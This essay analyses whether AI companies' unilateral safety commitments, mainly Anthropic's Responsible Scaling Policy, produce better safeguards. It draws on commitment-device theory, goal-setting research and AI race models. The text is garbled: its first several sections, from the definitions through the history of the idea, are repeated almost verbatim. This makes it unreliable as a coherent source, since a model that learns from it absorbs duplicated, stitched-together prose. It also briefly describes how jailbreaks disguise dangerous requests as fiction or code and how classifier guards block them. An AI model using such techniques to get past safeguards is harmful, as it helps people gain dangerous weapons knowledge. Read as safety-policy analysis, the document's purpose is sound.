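# Do AI developers' unilateral safety commitments produce better safeguards, and when do they fail?

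## What the commitments are, and what it would mean for them to work

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2023, several of them have published promises about models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a user through making a biological weapon. Many are if-then commitments, in which the company promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular ability. The level of ability that triggers the safeguard is called a capability threshold. A commitment is unilateral if the company makes it regardless of what its competitors do and without a law requiring it.

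Supporters believe these commitments work as forcing functions, which are rules or public goals that make an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone or neglect. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether the supporters are right, partly because so much of the record comes from one company. Anthropic published the first such policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and much of the testimony about the policy's effects comes from people who helped to write or run it.

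### One promise in full

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025, the same month the company first activated its stricter safeguards, so the policy's promise about weapons is a good example.

The "if" is a threshold that Anthropic named CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The "then" is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of required safeguards stricter than ASL-2, which was the baseline for Anthropic's models. Anthropic never fully specified ASL-4 and above.

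One half of ASL-3 addresses misuse and the other addresses theft. Misuse mostly means jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, perhaps by disguising them as fiction or code. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a forbidden area, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer. The main defence is a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks those in the forbidden area. On the web page that logs the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) still lists its plans from October 2024: guards that score an answer while the model is writing it, slower monitoring models that examine the output afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

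Those safeguards don't work once someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief can run the copy without them. The copy would still have the model's trained refusals, but Anthropic (2023) judged in the first version of the policy that an attacker could almost certainly train these away for under 1% of the original training cost. RAND, a US research institute, grades defences against weight theft from SL1 to SL5 by how strong an attacker they can stop.

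To meet the misuse half of ASL-3, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure and improve it) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help. It also had to use several layers of defence, fix jailbreaks promptly, keep monitoring, and ensure equivalent protection wherever a partner company hosts the model. The misuse half did not specify a number of testing hours or a passing score. The theft half required protection against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

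If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap would do, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one or, where security was the problem, to delete the weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

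The burden of proof matters as much as the safeguards. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model fell clearly short of it.

### Unilateral promises, joint pledges and laws

The same safety measure can be a unilateral commitment, a joint pledge or a legal duty. One example is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's models with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company committed to them "voluntarily and unilaterally". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary joint pledge from September 2026, recommends similar steps to the whole industry. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

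Unilateral and joint commitments overlap in practice, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its ASL-2 measures for released models overlapped substantially with pledges that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. It later wrote that its RSP also helps satisfy the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge from 2024. Safeguards that a joint pledge already covered don't show that a unilateral promise worked. ASL-3 is a better test because it went well beyond that baseline.

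Developers also have legal duties. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it handles duties under laws such as SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, in separate compliance documents. The policy itself remains a "voluntary framework", as Anthropic (2026) described it when announcing version 3.0.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR that year to develop and pitch it. He remembers three aims:

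- Create forcing functions. A company that has called a model unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, because missing its own public standard would be embarrassing.
- Build a testbed for regulation. Lawmakers find it easier to require a practice that companies already follow or endorse.
- Spread shared knowledge of the risks. Companies would tie test results to concrete accounts of how harm could come about, so that more people could agree on whether models were becoming dangerous.

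Bringing about a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was, he writes, "not a core goal".

Karnofsky has an interest here, because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0, and wrote his recollection on the day that version appeared without the old commitment to pause. The 2023 METR text he quotes partly supports him. It contained an escape clause under which a company could keep scaling if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

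Anthropic's first version was stricter than METR's suggestion. The company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so it could afford to. The loosening it foresaw was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. So I think both readings of the history have some merit. The designers may never have counted on a pause, but a reader of the 2023 policy had good reason to expect one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

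## What the commitments are, and what it would mean for them to work

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2023, several of these companies have published promises about models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a user through making a biological weapon. Many are if-then commitments, of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y will be in place." The level of ability that triggers the safeguard is called a capability threshold. A unilateral commitment is a promise that a company makes whatever its competitors do and without a law requiring it.

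Supporters believe these commitments work as forcing functions, which are rules or public goals that make an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone or neglect. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether this is true, partly because so much of the record comes from one company. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Much of the testimony about the policy's effects comes from people who helped write or run it.

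### One promise in full

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025, the month the company first activated its stricter safeguards, so that version's promise about weapons is a good example.

The "if" is Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The "then" is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that Anthropic requires. ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2, which was the baseline for Anthropic's models. Anthropic never fully specified ASL-4 and above.

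ASL-3 has two parts, one to prevent misuse and one to prevent theft. Misuse mostly means jailbreaks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway, perhaps by disguising the request as fiction or code. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a forbidden area, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer. The main defence is a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks those in the forbidden area. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) still lists its October 2024 plans for guards that score an answer while the model is writing it, slower monitoring models that examine the output in more depth, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

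None of that would stop someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they would have the model without its guards. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of the policy, judged that an attacker could almost certainly train away the model's own refusals for under 1% of the original training cost. RAND, a US research institute, grades defences against weight theft from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker they can stop.

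To meet the misuse half of ASL-3, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure and improve it) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model. It also had to use several layers of defence, fix jailbreaks promptly, keep monitoring, and ensure equivalent protection wherever a partner company hosts the model. The standard did not specify a number of testing hours or a pass mark. The other half required protection against theft of the model's weights by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can access the systems that process the weights.

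If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was adequate, Anthropic promised to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic said the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

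The burden of proof matters as much as the safeguards. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model fell clearly short.

### Unilateral promises, joint pledges and laws

The same safety measure can be a unilateral promise, a joint pledge or a legal duty. One example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's models with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company committed to them "voluntarily and unilaterally". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, is a joint pledge that recommends similar steps to the whole industry. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators included in legislation, which would make them a legal duty.

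In practice, unilateral and joint commitments overlap, which makes it harder to tell which one produced a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its ASL-2 measures for released models overlapped substantially with pledges that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. It later wrote that the RSP also helps satisfy the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge from 2024. A unilateral commitment deserves little credit for safeguards that a joint pledge already covered. ASL-3 is a better test of unilateral commitments because it required much more than that baseline.

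Developers also have safety duties set by law. Anthropic handles its duties under statutes such as California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in separate compliance documents, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The RSP itself remains a "voluntary framework", as Anthropic (2026) described it when announcing version 3.0.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR that year to develop and pitch it. He remembers three aims:

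- Create forcing functions. A company that has called a model unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, because missing its own public standard would be embarrassing.
- Build a testbed for regulation. Lawmakers find it easier to require a practice that companies already follow or endorse.
- Spread shared knowledge of the risks. Companies would tie test results to concrete accounts of how harm could come about, so that more people could agree on whether models were becoming dangerous.

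A substantial voluntary pause in AI development was, he writes, "not a core goal".

Karnofsky has an interest here, since he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He published his recollection on the day that version appeared, which no longer included the commitment to pause. The 2023 METR text he quotes partly supports him. Its escape clause allowed a company to keep scaling if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, but the company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

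Anthropic's first version was stricter than METR's suggestion. The company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It foresaw loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The designers may well never have counted on a pause, but readers of the 2023 policy had good reason to expect one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

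### The frameworks today, and the versions of Anthropic's

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published similar documents, though the companies differ a good deal in how much they promise.

| Company | Framework | Capability levels | What reaching a level sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 2026) | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1); novel ones (CB-2); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The company's own plans, starting with ASL-3 safeguards at CB-1; stricter measures only as recommendations to the industry |
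| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2025 edition) | High and Critical, in each area of risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (2025 edition) | Critical Capability Levels, specific to each area of risk | Security and deployment measures matched to the level |

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, while High, Critical and the Critical Capability Levels describe what a model can do, so ASL-3 and High are not equivalent. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but CB-2 is much more demanding. To meet it, a model would have to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

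Anthropic has revised its policy at least eight times:

- Version 1.0, 19 September 2023: the first edition, with definitions of ASL-2 and ASL-3 and the commitment to pause.
- Version 2.0, 15 October 2024: "ASL" now refers only to safeguards, where it had also referred to models. Anthropic replaces fixed tests with a written case that a model is far from the threshold, and lengthens the interval for testing accumulated improvements from three months to six.
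- Version 2.1, 31 March 2025: a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for automated AI research in place of one.
- Version 2.2, 14 May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders.
- Version 3.0, 24 February 2026: a complete rewrite. Anthropic introduces the Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the risk its models pose, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that it calls goals and not hard commitments.
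- Version 3.1, 2 April 2026: a clearer threshold for automated AI research.
- Version 3.2, 29 April 2026: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in overseeing the company, may request outside review of Risk Reports.
- Version 3.3, 26 May 2026: a revised CB-2 threshold.
- Version 3.4, 8 July 2026: another revision of the research threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

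Six of the eight revisions changed a threshold or its definition, so anyone asking whether Anthropic kept its promise has to specify which version.

### Five things "it works" could mean

A promise would reduce risk through a chain of effects, and people who call it a success often have different links in mind.

1. Attention. Staff and managers treat the safeguard as their problem. Karnofsky thinks most of the RSP's force lay here, in everyone knowing that leadership had publicly declared the goal. He recalls colleagues pointing out that if they changed a guard, they would have to explain why in the next public report.
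2. Money and staff. The company moves people and budgets. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees, an unusually concrete figure.
3. A safeguard built. For classifier guards this takes much more than a research result: engineers must fit them into the product, someone must deal with customers whose harmless questions they block, and partner companies must run them too.
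4. Measured robustness. People who try to break the safeguard fail, or need far more time and skill than before.
5. Lower risk. A catastrophe becomes less likely than it would otherwise have been.

The last step, from a working safeguard to less harm, is the hardest to establish. A safeguard could defeat every tester and still do nothing about stolen weights, or about a competitor's unguarded model that gives the same help. Nobody knows how large the original risk was, either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The people who worked on the safeguards could also have spent that time on something else. Karnofsky thinks the RSP produced real jailbreak resistance but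 is still "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth all the effort.

### The company nobody can observe

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present jailbreak resistance without something very much like the RSP. This can't be tested directly, because there is no otherwise identical company without such a policy to compare Anthropic with. Anthropic also had other motives to build safeguards. Amodei says, for example, that job candidates choose employers with responsible practices, and that rivals copy those practices once they start losing candidates. If he is right, Anthropic might have built some of the safeguards without any threshold requiring them.

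Comparing companies can give a misleading estimate of how much a safety promise matters. Firms that make strong promises may be the ones that already cared most about safety, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the promise's effect. The comparison can also understate it: if OpenAI adds a safeguard because Anthropic did, the difference between them shrinks even though Anthropic's promise may have led to both safeguards. Comparisons within one company avoid part of this problem. For example, Anthropic's safeguards for weapons questions, which its RSP covers, can be compared with those for other kinds of misuse, which it doesn't. But weapons are also where the possible harm is greatest, so Anthropic might have started there anyway.

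Each kind of evidence therefore covers only some of the links. Theory can identify the conditions under which a promise should change behaviour, but not by how much. Studies of other industries can compare firms that joined a voluntary scheme with firms that stayed out. This is the nearest available substitute for the missing second company, but it relies on an analogy between very different businesses. Company documents show what a firm promised and when. Insiders can describe attention and staffing, which outsiders rarely see, but they have jobs and reputations at stake. Outside tests measure a safeguard's robustness directly but don't show why the company built it.

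Audits can establish whether a company did what it promised, if the auditors get enough access. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was a more thorough check, for which Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Days later, in a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. It based that decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what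 it had observed in current models.

Cases in which a model reaches a threshold most directly test whether a company keeps its promise when doing so becomes burdensome. These cases are few, and the company usually decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to find that its models fell short of the higher thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

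## Theory: why a promise to oneself might change behaviour, and when it should not

A company that makes a unilateral commitment can also rewrite it, so it isn't obvious why the commitment should change what the company does. It might do so in at least four ways, by giving the company more to lose if it backslides, giving staff a clear target, helping departments coordinate, or exposing the company to embarrassment if it falls short.

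### Penalties and targets

People cut up their credit cards, keep no alcohol in the house, or go to a motel for the day to write. The economist Thomas Schelling had described many such tricks by 1984. Economists call them commitment devices. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines these as arrangements that make some of a person's future choices less attractive, to help them stick to their own plans. Hard devices carry real penalties, like a savings account that forfeits interest after a missed payment. Soft devices carry only psychological ones, like an account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

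Present bias is one explanation for why people need commitment devices. In a common model, a person multiplies the value of anything k periods away by βδ^k, where δ is ordinary impatience and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. Suppose β is one half and δ is 1, and a safeguard costs 6 to build and brings a benefit of 10 one period later. Well in advance, the planner halves both numbers, so the safeguard looks worthwhile, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 3. When the time comes to build it, the planner still halves the benefit but faces the full cost of 6, and so postpones. A penalty for postponing could make building the safeguard the better choice again.

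The penalty has to be large enough, though. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. If running turns out to hurt more than the exercise and the $1,000 are worth to her, she walks anyway and loses the money. People who overestimate their willpower may choose penalties that are too small. In a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions for 2007, 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded.

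This theory predicts that a safety promise works only if breaking it is worse for whoever made it than keeping it when the safeguard is due. The theory fits companies imperfectly. Bryan and colleagues exclude promises meant to influence other people, but an AI company may want its promise to influence regulators. They also exclude cases where the threat to the plan comes from outside the person who made it, but a competitor's new model may be what tempts a company to break its promise. Bryan and colleagues also admit that existing theory explains soft commitments poorly, because it's unclear why people don't treat them as cheap talk. This gap is serious because a voluntary safety policy relies largely on soft penalties.

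There is much more evidence on goals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argue that people with specific, difficult goals outperform people who are told to do their best. In a 1981 review by Locke and colleagues, cited by Mento, Steel and Karren, 96% of the laboratory and field studies supported this claim, and 84% supported the related claim that harder goals improve performance. These percentages show how consistently the effect appears, but not how large it is.

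*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) quotes Locke and Latham's view that a goal improves performance as long as the person is committed to it, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals. Goal-setting theory predicts that engineers will perform better when a safeguard has a stated pass mark than when they have only a general duty to be careful. It also predicts problems at AI companies, where the people building safeguards usually also have to meet a release date, which can conflict with the safeguard goal.

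### Colleagues and outsiders

Something is common knowledge in a company when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is useful when many departments have to support the same safeguard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the teams whose help Anthropic needed for jailbreak resistance had different managers, priorities and beliefs about what was dangerous. Without a declared goal, he thinks, some teams would have made jailbreak resistance a priority and others wouldn't, and the result would have been weak.

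Partial cooperation might achieve little when a safeguard needs every team to do its part. Suppose six teams each have an independent 80% chance of doing theirs. All six do so only 26% of the time. If a public goal raises each team's chance to 95%, the combined chance rises to 74%. So common knowledge of the goal should help most with safeguards that involve many departments, and very little with work that one team can finish alone. For this to work, staff have to believe that leadership means the promise, but the promise doesn't have to be irrevocable.

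The original proposal relied on embarrassment, which doesn't require an ironclad promise either. Karnofsky also expects a missed goal to annoy Anthropic's leaders, and he adds that "performance reviews will reflect this". The strength of that incentive depends on whether anyone notices the failure.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that compete over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed. In each round, outsiders may discover that a team has been careless about safety, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Suppose carelessness doubles a team's speed, so that its share of the market rises from a half to two thirds. If we ignore the cost of safety work and any prize for finishing first, a careless team earns more on average unless its chance of exposure is above one in four. The threat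 of embarrassment should therefore work best for promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report by a certain date. It should do much less for a promise to make successful jailbreaks "highly unlikely", because the company can argue about what that means.

### A worked example

An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows how these costs interact. A company has promised not to release a model until a safeguard is ready. Breaking the promise costs it 30, or more if there are legal penalties, and each month of delay costs 10. Extra effort costs 15 in total and brings the safeguard forward by three months.

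| Without extra effort, the safeguard would be | Make the effort | Wait | Break the promise | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready on time | 15 | 0 | 30 | What it would have done anyway |
| 4 months late | 25 | 40 | 30 | Makes the effort |
| 24 months late | 225 | 240 | 30 | Breaks the promise and makes no effort |
| 4 months late, with competition doubling the cost of delay | 35 | 80 | 30 | Breaks the promise and makes no effort |

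In the second row, for example, the effort costs 15 and leaves one month of delay, for a total of 25.

With the original numbers, the promise produces extra effort only if the safeguard would otherwise be between 1.5 and 4.5 months late. The company would rather wait if the delay is shorter and break its word if it is longer. The upper limit is 3 + (30 − 15)/10, where 3 is the number of months the effort saves, 30 is the cost of breaking the promise, 15 is the cost of the effort and 10 is the monthly cost of delay. Doubling the cost of delay lowers this limit to 3.75 months, and doubling the cost of breaking the promise raises it to 7.5.

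Real managers don't know how late a safeguard will be, and they can't put a single number on embarrassment. But the example shows how the same promise could lead to a lot of work in one year and none in another, even if the company's values stayed the same.

### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion from his experience at Anthropic. He thinks a public goal works best as a forcing function if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He compares this to running a 5K, where he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. In the worked example, the safeguard that would be four months late corresponds to the personal record, and the one that would be two years late corresponds to the world record. Advocates of goal-setting similarly advise managers to avoid goals so hard that employees see no point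 in trying.

The example counts only the company's own costs, so it leaves out the condition that a goal be robustly beneficial. That condition is about whether the same effort would reduce risk more elsewhere. Karnofsky asks, for instance, whether strong jailbreak resistance on a few subjects is better than moderate resistance on many.

His rule is plausible, but he derived it in hindsight from a handful of Anthropic's commitments, in a post defending the rewrite he led. Those same commitments can't also be used to test it. The rule is also hard to apply in advance. He describes robust protection against jailbreaks as achievable "at least, it turned out", which suggests that nobody was sure at the time.

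A bigger problem is that a company could meet every goal it chose for being achievable and still have dangerous models. Anthropic originally derived its requirements from what it thought would keep the risk low, and Karnofsky says this is incompatible with choosing goals because they are achievable. He accepts that meeting such goals may not make a model safe, and writes that he never believed these policies could bring the risk very low on their own.

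Critics can also object that companies allowed to choose achievable goals will choose easy ones. Even an honest goal can lead people to stop once they reach it. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study of New York taxi drivers, many of whom aimed to earn a fixed amount each day. On rainy days they reached it sooner and went home, when more people wanted a taxi.

Karnofsky concedes that flexibility to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing". He answers that outsiders can compare the goals and risk assessments that companies publish, so a company with weak ones will come under pressure to improve. This only partly answers the problem, because a company knows much better than outsiders which safeguards it would have finished anyway, and promising those doesn't change what it does. Karnofsky also says that the amount of pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

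### Flexible promises and rigid ones

Flexible promises also make motivated reasoning easier. When a safeguard becomes expensive, a company can persuade itself that the safeguard was never very important, and a vague policy lets it act on that belief. Karnofsky accepts this worry up to a point, but replies that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing.

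In the runner's dilemma, Rachel thinks before a session that running is worth the pain, but halfway through she disagrees. She might be giving in to temptation, or she might have remembered how much running hurts. Bryan and colleagues point out that her choices alone don't show whether she was better informed before the run or during it. Outsiders face the same problem when a company weakens a promise, because the company might have learned something, or it might be reacting to what its competitors have just released. The company's stated reasons help only if outsiders can check them against evidence.

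A rigid promise can also divert effort from work that it doesn't mention. In an experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe, students proofread a paragraph containing both grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given an explicit goal of correcting one. In another experiment, participants with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Applied to AI, these results suggest that a company with a strict target for one kind of misuse may neglect others, and that safeguards that are easy to measure may displace those that are harder to measure.

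Ordóñez and colleagues also rely on business disasters. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build the Pinto to a tight deadline, with a weight under 2,000 pounds and a price under $2,000. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Locke and Latham published a sharp reply, accusing Ordóñez and colleagues of relying too heavily on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship, as CBS News reported.

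The critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), quotes more of the reply. Locke and Latham accepted an experiment in which goals led people to cheat, but asked, "is this a typical finding?" They also said they had been among the first to warn of the dangers. The critics agreed that the finding wasn't typical, but argued that most goal-setting experiments give participants no opportunity to cheat or to neglect anything that matters.

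Locke and Latham are right that the Pinto story can't show how often goals cause harm. Ford might have cut corners anyway because it was losing customers to foreign rivals. But the proofreading result doesn't depend on anecdotes, and both sides agree that specific goals narrow people's attention. So the risk of diverted effort is real for AI safeguards, though neither side's evidence shows how large it is.

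### How harsh consequences bias measurement

An if-then commitment depends on a measurement. If crossing a threshold would halt a release, everyone who wants the release has a reason to hope that the model scores below it. In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their performance than people without one, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal. Ordóñez and colleagues name lax oversight and financial incentives among the conditions that make this kind of cheating more likely. Both may be present when an AI company tests its own models.

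In that experiment, people misreported a result they knew. But a company can reach a biased conclusion without anyone lying, because evidence about dangerous abilities is often ambiguous. Staff may ask for stronger proof that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Karnofsky has described feeling this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

The company in the worked example might also be able to decide, on weak grounds, that its model hasn't reached the threshold. This would cost it 28, because some staff would object and outsiders might find out. If the safeguard would be four months late, the company still chooses the extra effort, which costs 25. If the safeguard would be 24 months late, the company chooses to decide that the threshold hasn't been reached, because openly breaking its promise would cost 30.

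Now suppose a tougher penalty doubles the company's loss from breaking the promise to 60. If the convenient reading were unavailable, the company would make the extra effort for safeguards up to 7.5 months late, instead of 4.5. When that reading is available, the limit is 4.3 months under either penalty, because beyond that point the company loses less by misreading the test than by making the effort. The tougher penalty therefore has no effect unless the company also loses more by misreading the test.

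Karnofsky's remedy is to soften the consequences, because he thinks a company will find it easier to publish an honest account of its risks if reaching a particular conclusion doesn't oblige it to stop work. That may well make reports more accurate, but it also weakens the company's incentive to have the safeguard ready. The alternative is to let outsiders measure the risks, which keeps the consequences and makes it harder to interpret the results in the company's favour. In theory this is better, provided the outsiders get enough access and don't depend on the company's goodwill.

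### Acting alone in a race

The worked example treats competition as a fixed penalty for delay, but real competitors respond to one another. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each firm chooses a level of safety, more safety slows a firm down, and the fastest firm wins. Any firm can improve its chances by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

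Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs deciding how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three. Each lab has an incentive to go too fast because it bears only part of the danger its own speed adds, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule on research spending would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

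These numbers aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their computing power for research. The conclusion is also limited to speed, because the main model holds fixed the share of computing power each lab uses for safety. When Gan makes every racing lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. So in this model, safety work reduces the risk even if nobody slows down, though by much less than a common rule on speed does.

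Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) are more optimistic about restraint between self-interested firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge when it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist.

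This result comes from comparing lost profit growth with the risk of disaster. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms advanced at full speed, and safety knowledge improves at half that speed. Slowing down to match safety knowledge would then cut each firm's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms do better by slowing down together if racing would carry an effective disaster risk of at least 5% a year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states to find how harmful uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest.

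Fudenberg and Koh also find that a firm can gain by pausing alone, because its rival wants to avoid disaster too. In their pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader pauses once its capabilities are far enough ahead of safety. Karnofsky objects to unilateral pauses partly because some companies close to the frontier would see one as an opportunity. The trailing firm in this model also uses the pause to catch up, so the outcome depends on whether it then slows down. That is determined by how dangerous it believes the technology is and how much of its rival's work it can see. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

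Experimental evidence suggests that a company that makes a safety promise while leading might not keep it after falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices reflected how the race began, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. However, a simplified game is weak evidence about how a company's board would act.

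In theory, agreements with enforcement do better. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models commitments between two developers in which peers or an institution punish those who break them, and finds them highly effective at promoting the behaviour that is best for the group. But those commitments are joint, and a company acting alone has no partner to punish it.

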